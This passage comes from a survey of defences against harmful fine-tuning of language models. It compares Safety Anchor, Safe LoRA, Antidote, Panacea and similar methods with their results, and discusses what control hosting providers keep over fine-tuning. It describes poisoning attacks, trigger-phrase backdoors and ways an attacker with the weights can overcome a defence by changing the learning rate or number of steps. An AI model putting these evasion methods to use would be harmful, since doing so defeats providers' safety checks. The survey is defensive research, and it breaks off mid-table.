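The paper proposes two ways of getting s. The first uses a logistic regression that reads the hidden embeddings at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, and predicts whether the answer will be harmful. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was above 0.9 on every model family. In the second, a separate 20-billion-parameter model grades answers from both the current and the aligned model. This takes much more compute, because those two models have to write answers during training. With either method, the provider can compute the aligned model's token probabilities on the customer's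 data once and store them, so it doesn't have to keep a second model running for the KL term.

In their main test, Goel and colleagues trained five models of three to eight billion parameters for 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples from HEx-PHI, with no benign data. After ordinary fine-tuning, 96% to 97% of attacks succeeded. The rate was between 1.7% and 9.1% with adaptive regularisation, between 4.3% and 14.0% with constrained fine-tuning, and between 63% and 69% with Lisa. On two of the five models, constrained fine-tuning did as well as adaptive regularisation or nearly as well. But when every example is harmful, s should be high throughout and the penalty hardly has to adapt, so this experiment mainly shows that a strong KL penalty works. The case for adapting the penalty depends on results with mixed and benign data, where a fixed strong penalty would obstruct the customer's task. Goel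 and colleagues describe accuracy on Alpaca and GSM8K in those settings as competitive.

Methods that rely on detecting risk have more difficulty with data that look harmless. In a version of the obedient-agent attack with 100 examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 3.4% to 22.8%, and adaptive regularisation reduced it only to 16.0%. It worked far better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut the rate from 19.7% to 0.8%. Antibody's weights could have the same problem, since a model would not normally refuse the requests in those conversations.

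### Surgery and attention sinks

Surgery penalises a pattern in the model's attention. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink. A head's sink value is the average attention that the other tokens give the sink.

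Liu and colleagues compared sink values on harmful answers and on refusals. For head h, the sink divergence is

d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals),

where α_h is the sink value. About half the heads had a positive divergence, and the number grew as customers' data became more harmful. Surgery therefore uses the regulariser

R(θ) = average over heads of max(0, d_h),

with λ = 300. For three heads with divergences of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.04, R is 0.02 and the penalty is 6. The negative head contributes nothing, because the aim is only to get every head to zero or below.

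The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the results. In models trained with Lisa, the number of positive heads rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful ratio went from 0 to 0.5. A more direct test switched off positive heads to see whether the model became safer. *Surgery* reports the outcome inconsistently, saying in one passage that harmfulness increased and in others that it fell.

The defence still performed well. The experiments train all the weights of Llama3-8B-Instruct for five epochs on 1,000 GSM8K examples at p = 0.1.

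| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy | Time (hours) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.6 | 64.7 | 0.19 | 97.4 |
| Lisa | 14.8 | 69.5 | 0.42 | 148.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 17.6 | 67.6 | 0.28 | 114.3 |
| Surgery | 8.9 | 68.5 | 0.24 | 102.5 |

Surgery also required the least computing of these three defences. Its harmful score stayed between 8.3 and 9.7 for uploads of 500 to 2,500 examples, and it also protected against prompts from outside BeaverTails. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, it scored 9.5, compared with 28.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the defence's strength, λ, needs some care. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, raising λ from 300 to 500 nearly doubled the harmful score, from 11.3 to 22.2, and lowered accuracy by about four points.

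### Safety Anchor

Lu and colleagues concluded from their tests on weights and embeddings that there are too many ways around a constraint inside the model. Their method, safety bottleneck regularisation, constrains the final hidden embedding e, the last vector before the output. To choose the next token, the model multiplies e by a fixed vector v_t for each possible token t, and the products e · v_t determine the probabilities. Earlier layers can affect the output only through e. If e stays the same for a given prompt and the vectors v_t are frozen, the probabilities for the first token of the answer also stay the same.

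Before the customer's run, the provider picks a few harmful prompts, called anchors, and stores the aligned model's final embedding at the end of each. During the run it minimises

L(θ) + λ · (1/K) Σ ‖e(xₖ; θ) − e(xₖ; θ₀)‖²,

where x₁ to x_K are the anchors. In effect, this is another way of protecting the start of a refusal. Unlike constrained fine-tuning, it leaves the customer's own prompts alone, so it need not interfere with one-word answers.

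The experiments use Llama3.1-8B with LoRA, 1,000 customer examples at p = 0.1 (700 for AlpacaEval), 20 epochs and eight anchors. On SST2, the harmful score was 5.8, against 67.8 for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy was 94.2, against 94.6. Averaged over four tasks, the harmful score was 5.7, against 70.7, and accuracy was 78.2, against 78.1. Training took 7% longer. A single anchor was enough to lower the harmful score to about 6. Against the trigger-phrase attack that Vaccine failed to stop, the method's harmful score was 4.7 with the phrase present, compared with 16.9 for constrained fine-tuning and 31.4 for Lisa.

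An anchor prompt about bombs can also protect against questions about tax fraud, apparently because harmful prompts have similar final embeddings, and holding one in place holds the others. Lu and colleagues found that the final embeddings of unseen harmful prompts were about 2.5 from the anchor's on average, compared with about 6.8 for SST2 prompts. The position of the constraint also matters a great deal. The same penalty gave a harmful score of 55.9 at layer 30 and reached 5.8 only at the final layer, 32.

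SST2 prompts are easy to distinguish from the anchors, though, because they all share one template and ask for a single word about a film review. A poison-control service would be a harder test. Its legitimate prompts would lie much closer to the anchors, so the penalty might stop the model from learning new answers to the service's prompts.

Lu and colleagues extended training on SST2 to 50 epochs. They report that some earlier defences failed by epoch 5, that the existing defences they tested exceeded a harmful score of 30 within ten epochs, and that their own method remained effective throughout. With batches of 32, five epochs are only about 160 steps and 50 epochs about 1,560. The common test bed runs for 4,000 steps, in smaller batches, so a 50-epoch run is not extreme for a paying customer. The early failures may partly reflect settings that the defences' designers had tuned for other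 models and batch sizes. That would not explain the new method's success over the same 50 epochs, but the provider was still computing the anchor penalty at every step.

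## Repairing the model after fine-tuning

A penalty at the fine-tuning stage has to hold for as long as the run lasts. The provider can also let the run finish and correct the weights afterwards, which researchers call realignment. This operation takes the fine-tuned model, with weights θ_ft, and returns a repaired model that should refuse harmful requests again and still do the customer's task. Most methods also use the aligned model θ₀, so that the provider can compute the update

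Δ = θ_ft − θ₀.

Some repair methods also need an unaligned model or a harmful dataset to identify which changes to remove. Removing all of Δ, the change in weights from fine-tuning, would restore the aligned model exactly, but the customer would lose the training they paid for. The difficulty is removing the harmful changes while keeping the useful ones.

Realignment appeals to providers because it starts from whatever weights the customer's run produced, so they don't have to predict the attack. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, turned to it after finding that earlier defences weakened when the run used a higher learning rate or more epochs. The provider also keeps a copy of the fine-tuned weights, θ_ft, so it can try several strengths of repair, measure harmful score and accuracy for each, and deploy the best. Repeating the full safety training for every customer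 would cost too much, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, so many methods edit the weights directly. People who download a model and fine-tune it in good faith can use the same methods, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers them a patch that needs no training, but an attacker who holds the weights would leave the repair out.

### Adding a safety vector

The simplest repair is an addition. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), which computes a safety vector

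δ = θ₀ − θ_u,

where θ_u is an unaligned version of the model, and deploys θ_ft + γδ. The method assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights by a useful shift t and also pushes them back along the safety vector by some amount λ. The repaired model is then

θ₀ + t − (λ − γ)δ.

If λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the repair reduces the damage from 0.8δ to 0.3δ. The provider cannot observe λ, so it has to choose γ by testing. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

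RESTA obtains θ_u by fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The safety vector is therefore this harmful fine-tuning update with its sign reversed. If θ_u were the pre-trained model, the vector would also contain everything that made the chat model helpful. An optional step, DARE, sets a random 30% of the elements of Δ to zero and divides the rest by 0.7. This keeps the expected update the same, but fewer of its elements can interfere with the safety vector.

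Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on five benign datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, code, and mathematics. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. On their own set, CatQA, it fell from 33.6% to 12.2% with LoRA, compared with 2.2% for the original model. The other three sets are the fairer test because the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from CatQA. The repair was less complete in Chinese, where the unsafe share on a translated CatQA fell from 55.1% to 37.8%.

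With LoRA, the repair lowered the five task scores by an average of only about 0.8 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative loss of 2.41%. But none of the five datasets contained harmful examples, so the results concern accidental damage. Deliberate damage may push the weights much further back along δ.

### Safe LoRA's projection

Safe LoRA decides layer by layer which parts of the update to keep. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the published weights of a base model and its chat version, and compute for each layer the alignment matrix

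V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

They treat V as spanning a safety-related subspace of the possible weight changes. The matrix that projects an update onto this subspace is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Fine-tuning with LoRA has changed the layer by ΔW. The method compares this change with its projection using the cosine similarity

s = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖ĈΔW‖),

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices element by element and adds up the results. If s is below a threshold τ, the provider replaces ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone. The method needs no data and no training.

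For a two-dimensional example, let V = (3, 4), which has length 5. The projection of an update d onto V is V multiplied by (V · d)/25. Suppose fine-tuning changed one layer by (2, 1). The dot product with V is 10, so the projection is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2. The update itself has length √5 ≈ 2.24, so s = 2/2.24 ≈ 0.89. Suppose another layer changed by (2, −1). Its dot product with V is 2, so its projection is (0.24, 0.32), with length 0.4, and s ≈ 0.18. With τ = 0.35, the provider keeps (2, 1) and replaces (2, −1) with (0.24, 0.32), which shortens that update by 82%.

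The example also exposes a gap in the reasoning, because the method would keep all of an update that exactly reverses safety training. That update, (−3, −4), is its own projection onto V, so s = 1. Projection removes only the part of an update perpendicular to V and keeps movement along V in either direction. RESTA, by contrast, is based on the assumption that the damage lies in exactly this reversed direction.

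In a real layer, V is a matrix, and if it is square and invertible, Ĉ reduces to the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues still report good results with Ĉ, perhaps because V was close to singular and the computed inverse was inexact. Their main results appear to use a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.17. C also rescales the update, so it is not a true projection. In the example, it would turn (2, −1) into (1.2, 1.6), which is five times as long as the exact projection.

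Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and no other data. This raised the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse from 3.0% to 95.8%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.0%. However, they projected every layer and had no customer task to preserve, so discarding the update would have worked just as well.

A mixed dataset of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples is a better test. Projecting about 11% of the layers lowered the share of prompts the model didn't refuse from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summary score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, and the original model had scored 34%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct the share of unrefused prompts fell from 20.6% to 10.3%, but the provider had to project about 35% of the layers. SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, did slightly better there, at 8.5%.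 The right number of layers evidently varies between models, so the provider has to tune τ.

### Antidote's pruning

Antidote looks for individual weights that produce harmful answers and sets them to zero. (AntiDote, with a capital D, is a separate method that uses bi-level training to make open-weight models resist tampering.) The provider runs a harmful dataset through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight w_j the score

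h_j = average over the dataset of |w_j| · ‖X_j‖,

where X_j is the activation that the weight multiplies. This is the Wanda score, which its inventors designed for shrinking models by deleting unimportant weights. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 4 scores 2, and a weight of 2 on an input of size 0.5 scores 1, so the smaller weight matters more here. Antidote turns the original purpose round and deletes the weights with the highest scores, up to a chosen share α of the total.

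Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples with p = 0.2 and scored the weights on 2,000 other harmful examples.

| Customer's task | Harmful score, no repair | Harmful score, Antidote | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 79.4 | 64.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| AGNEWS | 79.6 | 69.5 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.8 | 65.3 | 21.9 | 16.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 73.8 | 60.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 |

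According to the paper's text, the repair lowers harmful score by 11.75 points and accuracy by 3.08 points on average. The results in the table average slightly larger drops of 12.7 and 3.4 points. Around 65% of answers to harmful prompts are still unsafe after the repair, and the model fine-tuned on mathematics problems loses over a quarter of its accuracy.

Antidote's more distinctive result is that the harmful score after repair changes little with the harmful ratio p. On SST2, the score stayed between 61.2 and 64.6 as p rose from 0.05 to 0.5. With clean data, it was 52.9 with the repair and 52.3 without it, so pruning gave no benefit. The repair took 0.04 hours, compared with 1.70 hours for safety training and fine-tuning together.

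A larger α gives more safety and less accuracy. Pruning 1% of the weights gave a harmful score of 73.6 and an accuracy of 95.0 on SST2, 10% gave 64.6 and 93.4, and 25% gave 57.0 and 80.1. (The paper states a default of 20%, but its main SST2 results match the 10% setting.)

The pruned weights are probably not specific to harmful output. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on the customer's benign examples instead of harmful ones, the average harmful score rose only from 67.4 to 68.5. Scoring the weights with no data, which amounts to deleting the largest ones, gave a harmful score of 72.1, compared with 69.3 for 1,000 harmful examples. The Wanda score measures how much a weight contributes to the layer's output on harmful text, and many of those weights must also contribute to grammar, facts and the rest of the model's writing. This would explain why accuracy falls along with the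 harmful score.

### Panacea's perturbation

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, began with an even blunter repair, adding Gaussian noise to the fine-tuned weights. Stronger noise made the model safer, but at the strongest setting accuracy on the customer's task was 0.7%. They then replaced the random direction with the one that raises the harmful loss h fastest:

ε = ρ · ∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖.

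This is Booster's simulated attack with the sign reversed, so the weights move up the harmful loss instead of down it. Panacea computes ε repeatedly during the customer's run, while training the weights to maximise

λ(h(θ + ε) − h(θ)) − L(θ).

The first term rewards weights from which the perturbation will raise the harmful loss a long way, and the second is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. A run goes as follows:

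1. Compute ∇L on a batch of the customer's data and ∇h on a batch of the provider's harmful data.
2. Calculate ε from ∇h, move the weights temporarily to θ + ε and compute the harmful gradient there.
3. Return to θ and update it with both terms of the objective.
4. After the last training step, add the latest ε permanently.

Unlike the three methods above, Panacea therefore requires the provider to control the training as well as the finished model. The training may matter less than the perturbation added at the end. For a GSM8K customer at p = 0.1, ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 45.8. Panacea's training without the perturbation gave 44.3, and adding the perturbation lowered this to 20.1. Making λ ten times smaller raised the score only to 22.5. A provider might get much of the benefit from one uphill step after ordinary fine-tuning, but Panacea's training could still help protect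 accuracy from that step.

Averaged over five harmful ratios on GSM8K, Panacea reduced the harmful score from 40.3 to 19.1, with accuracy of 16.2% compared with 15.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Antidote's results in the same experiment were similar, at 22.3 and 16.3%. Panacea reduced the harmful score less on other tasks, by 9.8 points on AGNEWS and 4.4 on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues also tested the repair when the customer's harmful examples came from a different source than the provider's, which most of this literature does not do. The harmful score on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 74.6 to 11.7 at a harmful ratio of 0.05, and from 84.8 to 41.7 at a ratio of 0.1. The repair clearly transfers to unfamiliar harmful data, but doubling the share of that data more than tripled the harmful score that remained after repair.

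### Later comparisons

*Panacea* also compares three of these methods on finished chat models. The harmful scores below are for p = 0.1.

| Model | No repair | Safe LoRA | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 47.2 | 46.8 | 37.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemma2-9B-It | 54.4 | 56.8 | 31.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 29.9 | 23.3 | 19.8 |
| Average | 43.5 | 44.5 | 30.5 | 23.7 |

Average accuracy was 54.7 without repair, 54.8 with Safe LoRA, 52.2 with Antidote and 54.5 with Panacea. On Llama2, however, Panacea lowered accuracy from 20.0 to 17.2. Safe LoRA changed neither safety nor accuracy, which suggests that its threshold left almost every layer unchanged. If so, the settings were at fault and not necessarily the method, but a provider could make the same mistake.

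Safe LoRA did better in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tested it after fine-tuning on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. The method reduced harmful responses from 21.4% to zero on Llama-2-7B, but only from 25.5% to 11.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. *SaLoRA* (2025) likewise found that post-hoc methods, including Safe LoRA, improve safety after benign fine-tuning but don't fully restore it. Much of Safe LoRA's reputation may come from tests on Llama-2, whose refusals seem unusually easy to recover.

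Antidote did poorly when Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Safety at One Shot* on Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on harmless database queries. It reduced the attack success rate only from 15.4% to 10.8%, and it lowered the score on the customer's task from 99.4 to 92.5. Because harmless data had weakened the model's safety, there may have been few distinctively harmful weights to find.

Zhang and colleagues got far better results by further training the model for ten epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a refusal. This took 0.02 GPU hours, reduced the attack success rate to zero and left the task score at 99.4. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the same repair lowered the attack success rate from 95.5% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 98.8% to 10.0% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 98.5% to 16.4% on Mistral-7B-Instruct.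 All three rates are lower than those of the models before any fine-tuning. A model that refuses more than it originally did may also refuse more harmless requests, and scores on database queries would not reveal this.

If one example is enough to repair the model, harmful fine-tuning must leave intact most of what the model learned in safety training. According to Zhang and colleagues, one example is enough because the gradient of the safety loss lies mostly in a few directions, and these point almost opposite to the gradients from harmful data.

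Further training can also make a model worse. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tried several methods of retraining damaged models. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, generally restored the most safety but reduced the models' usefulness. Some other methods made models with robust safeguards less safe. A provider that repaired every model as a precaution could therefore damage some that had nothing wrong with them.

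### Overlap between safety and the customer's task

RESTA and Safe LoRA rely on the idea that safety occupies directions in weight space that customers' tasks mostly don't use. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They computed the difference between each aligned model and its base model, much as Safe LoRA does, and extracted the directions that account for most of it. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed those directions from the resulting weight update.

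Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the alignment directions reduced harm about as much as removing the same number of random directions, but it lowered accuracy more.

Ponkshe and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to Safe LoRA, in which they kept only the part of the update inside the subspace. Compared with keeping an equally large random part, this preserved more accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics data, but also more harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmful data. They conclude that these directions are simply the ones in which any change has a large effect on the model's behaviour.

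These findings are hard to reconcile with Safe LoRA's stated rationale, but not with its results on dialogue summaries. Replacing an update with a much shorter one undoes part of the fine-tuning in that layer, and undoing the most unusual changes in a few layers may help regardless of what V represents. A useful control would shrink the updates in the same layers by the same amount without changing their direction. If that worked equally well, the alignment matrix would matter only for choosing the layers.

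Some selective repairs can still work despite the overlap. Zhang and colleagues restored safety with almost no loss of performance on the customer's task, but they learned the correction through training instead of choosing a subspace in advance.

### Backdoors

A customer can also hide the damage behind a trigger phrase. Li and colleagues applied Antidote and Safe LoRA to small models that comply with harmful requests after a Shakespearean quotation. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model did not refuse, out of 50 that included the trigger.

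| Model | Before Antidote | After Antidote | Before Safe LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 98 | 74 | 62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84 | 44 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 70 | 62 | 36 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The starting values differ by up to ten points for the same attack on the same model, so small changes mean little. Antidote helped one model greatly and seriously damaged another. On Llama-3.2-3B, compliance without the trigger also rose, from 4% to 88%, which means that pruning had destroyed the model's remaining refusals. Llama-3.2-3B is a base model without its own safety training, and Li and colleagues suggest that pruning such models is especially risky. Safe LoRA was more consistent and never caused a collapse like this, but three of the five models still complied with more than half of the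 triggered prompts.

Both methods also depend on the damage being in the weights they edit. Li and colleagues tested Safe LoRA against a malicious LoRA adapter that changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Safe LoRA lowered the attack's success rate by at most four points. The researchers suggest that base and chat models differ mainly in their attention layers, so the difference is little help in correcting the other layers.

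A different attack, EmbedX, hides its trigger in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they enter the model. Antidote prunes the linear layers and Safe LoRA edits the adapters, so neither touches these vectors. Antidote left the attack practically unchanged in all six tests on Llama models. Safe LoRA eliminated it in one of six tests. In another, on Qwen3-4B, Safe LoRA lowered a news classifier's accuracy from 90% to 58%, but the trigger still worked 99.8% of the time.

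## Why these defences depend on control of training

Antidote and Safe LoRA edit a model that the provider still holds, and the provider decides whether to deploy the result. The penalties and schedules used during fine-tuning work because the provider runs the training. An attacker with full weight access decides instead how to train the model, whether to edit it and whether to deploy it. Some services now fall between these two cases. They let customers set the learning rate, write the training loop or download the trained weights, and each of these options removes some of the provider's control.

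### What a hosting provider controls

Between the upload and the model's retirement, a provider that hosts the model can:

- screen the customer's data
- choose the loss, including any penalty
- set the learning rate and the number of steps
- repair the model after training
- test the model before deployment
- monitor its answers once it is live
- withdraw it.

Research papers mostly test these defences one at a time. A service can use all of them, so if one fails, another may still keep a harmful model from reaching the public.

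Even an imperfect filter removes most harmful data. In the filtering test described earlier, the BeaverTails classifier missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If the same rates held for the common test bed, with 900 film-review sentences and 100 harmful examples, the filter would let through about 8 harmful examples and discard about 33 harmless ones. The harmful share of the data would fall from 10% to just under 1%. In *Vaccine*, an ordinarily aligned model had a harmful score of 49.8 after fine-tuning on data that was 1% harmful, only slightly above the 48.6 for clean data.

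The provider could also use the number of flags to decide whether to reject the whole upload or question the customer. A clean upload of 1,000 examples should produce about 36 flags and the poisoned one about 125. At a harmful ratio of 1%, the expected number is about 45, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation in a clean upload. Screening therefore works best against heavily poisoned uploads. A determined customer can also evade it with data that look harmless.

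A provider can also test the finished model, whatever the training data looked like. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, such as illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model's deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. According to the same guide, OpenAI accepts uploads of as few as ten examples. Qi and colleagues needed no more than that to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, so testing the model's behaviour is a valuable second check. It can still miss a model that behaves well until a secret phrase appears in the prompt.

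The harmful scores in earlier sections do not account for output monitoring. Most of them count the answers that the BeaverTails classifier flags. A provider that ran the same classifier on every answer could withhold all the flagged ones, however badly the customer's data had damaged the model. The filter would still miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones. But a model with a harmful score of 60 is a much smaller problem behind such a filter than on the computer of someone who can run it without one.

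As a last resort, a provider can withdraw a model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. This is a routine retirement, for which the company normally gives months of notice, but its policy allows a faster timeline when there are safety concerns. A developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

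### Access between data-only uploads and full weights

The table shows which controls the provider keeps as customers get more access, assuming that the provider hosts the model until the customer downloads the LoRA adapter.

| Control | Customer uploads data only | Customer sets epochs and learning rate | Customer writes the training loop | Customer downloads the adapter | Full weight access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
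| Data screening | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Loss and penalties | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Learning rate and steps | yes | within limits | no | no | no |
| Repair | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Testing before deployment | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Output monitoring | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Withdrawal | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Most researchers who study hosted fine-tuning, including Huang and colleagues in their survey, assume the first kind of access. Commercial services have given customers more control. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* explains how to set the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate, and Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same three settings, each with an automatic default.

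Honest customers have ordinary reasons to change these settings. OpenAI advises them to start with the defaults, add one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data closely enough, and raise the learning-rate multiplier if training does not seem to converge. Both changes also strengthen the effect of any harmful examples in the data. The provider can limit the range of values, but testing a defence at a single learning rate does not show that it works across the allowed range.

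OpenAI's fine-tuning service is also closing. It has been closed since 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and since 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027. Anyone who wants a defence for hosted fine-tuning in 2027 will also have to consider other kinds of service.

Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets customers write the loss function, the training loop and the evaluations in a short program on their own computer, while the company runs the computation on its GPUs. The customer's program calls one function to compute gradients and another to update the weights. A provider that offers this cannot add a proximal term or an anchor penalty without taking away some of the control over training that it sells. It still receives the training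 data, so it can screen them and close an account.

Thinking Machines' Tinker service trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and lets customers download them for use elsewhere. Baseten, an infrastructure company, similarly lets customers write their own training loops and download the checkpoints. An adapter works only with the original weights, so an adapter for a model with secret weights is useless outside the service. When the weights are public, a customer who downloads the adapter can run the fine-tuned model elsewhere, and the provider no longer controls testing, monitoring or withdrawal.

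People who could download the base model anyway gain computing power from such a service, but no new kind of access. Tinker, for example, supports Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters and takes far more hardware to train than most individuals own. A service could therefore make some attacks on large open models harder by refusing suspicious training jobs, but it could not stop attackers who have enough hardware of their own.

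### Which defences travel with the weights

A training run can be written as

θ_T = A(θ₀, D, η, T),

where θ₀ stands for the released weights, A for the training procedure, D for the data, η for the learning rate and T for the number of steps. A fine-tuning-stage defence, such as Lisa, is a choice of A. A post-fine-tuning defence is a further operation on θ_T. Someone with full weight access chooses A, D, η and T and decides what to do with the result. The developer supplies only θ₀, and a file of weights cannot make anyone use a particular training procedure.

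An attacker who holds the weights can leave out a fine-tuning-stage defence, so the relevant result in a paper on such defences is usually the one for ordinary fine-tuning. In the SST2 experiment by Lu and colleagues, for instance, an attacker who left out the anchor penalty would get a harmful score of 67.8 instead of 5.8. An honest downloader could use these defences, but they don't protect against someone who wants the harmful model.

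Alignment-stage defences change θ₀ itself, so an attacker has to start from the defended weights, at least if no undefended model of similar ability is available. In *Self-Destructive Language Models* (the published version of the SEAM paper), Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026) prefer these defences partly because they apply to both open and closed models. Wang and colleagues also drop the assumption that the attack goes through a fine-tuning service, and consider an attacker who has the weights and can adjust the learning rate and optimiser.

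A defence of this kind would have to let honest downloaders customise the model, and SEAM seems to do so. After harmless fine-tuning, the SEAM-defended model's accuracy was 94.4% on SST2 and 17.3% on GSM8K, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the undefended model.

But changes to θ₀ can only affect what later training does, and so far they have withstood only a limited amount of it. Wang and colleagues argue that most earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data, which is why higher learning rates and larger harmful datasets still break them. Even SEAM's trap depends on the length of the attack. Its designers worried that a short run might end before the model lost much of its general ability, so they added a term that raises the harmful loss and forces the attacker to take more steps.

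Making an attack more expensive can still be worthwhile. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, distinguish between a safety setting, in which nobody is trying to break the model, and a security setting, in which a motivated attacker is. In the safety setting, a company that downloads a model and trains it on badly cleaned data will probably use common hyperparameters and stop when its own task works, so a defence that survives such a run prevents accidents. In the security setting, the extra expense deters people with little skill or money, but Rosati and colleagues concede that it would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons.

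However, the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, so a defence that made it ten times as expensive would still have left the price below $2.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model starts at a distance of 1 from harmful behaviour, and that each step of harmful training removes 1% of the remaining distance. After t steps the distance is 0.99ᵗ. If the attack succeeds once the distance reaches a tenth, it needs

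t = ln 0.1 / ln 0.99 ≈ 229,

or about 230 steps. An alignment-stage defence now slows the process tenfold, so each step removes only 0.1%. The provider allows 500 steps per customer.

| Who chooses the settings | Learning rate | Steps | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, no defence | standard | 500 | 0.7% |
| Provider, with the defence | standard | 500 | 61% |
| Customer doubles the learning rate | 2 × standard | 500 | 37% |
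| Customer also doubles the epochs | 2 × standard | 1,000 | 14% |
| Attacker trains for longer | standard | 2,300 | 10% |
| Attacker raises the learning rate | 10 × standard | 230 | 10% |

Every row except the first describes the same defended model. The defence looks excellent when the provider controls training, since the customer's run ends with most of the distance still to cover. An attacker with the weights can continue training to about 2,300 steps. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, the attacker can instead raise the rate tenfold and finish in about 230 steps, as if there were no defence. The middle rows show that a service can lose much of the benefit without releasing the weights if it lets customers choose their own settings.

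The assumptions in the constructed example are crude, because a harmful score is not a distance and a defence may not slow training by the same factor at every learning rate. Rosati and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the second assumption. They fine-tuned models on harmful data from BeaverTails and stopped each run once the classifier rated 60% of answers harmful. At a learning rate of 1e-6, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B reached this threshold in 293 steps, whereas a RepNoise model had not reached it after 2,597. At 3e-5, the undefended model needed 40 steps and the RepNoise model 63. The defence therefore slowed the attack by a factor of more than 8.8 at the low rate but only about 1.6 at the high one, although the comparison isn't exact because the two models may have different base models. The constructed example favours the defender by assuming that the factor stays at ten.

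Raising the learning rate 30-fold also cut the undefended model's steps by a factor of only about seven. An attacker might therefore need a larger increase than the example suggests, or both a higher rate and a longer run.

### Learning rate and epochs in the hosted setting

Defences can fail in this way even when a provider controls everything. Huang and colleagues designed Antidote after testing two alignment-stage defences, Vaccine and RepNoise, and two fine-tuning-stage defences, Lisa and LDIFS. They varied the learning rate of the customer's run with the number of epochs fixed at 20 and, separately, varied the number of epochs with the learning rate fixed at 1e-5. For all four defences, harmful scores tended to rise with both the learning rate and the number of epochs. They call this the hyperparameter sensitivity issue.

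A higher learning rate or a longer fine-tuning run can overcome the robustness a model acquired during safety training. If the provider instead adds a penalty during fine-tuning, larger steps can carry the weights so far from the aligned model that training no longer settles near it.

The main experiment uses 5,000 customer examples from SST2 and a learning rate of 1e-4, ten times the common test bed's rate. The table gives harmful scores, and the average is over five harmful ratios.

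| Method | No harmful data | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
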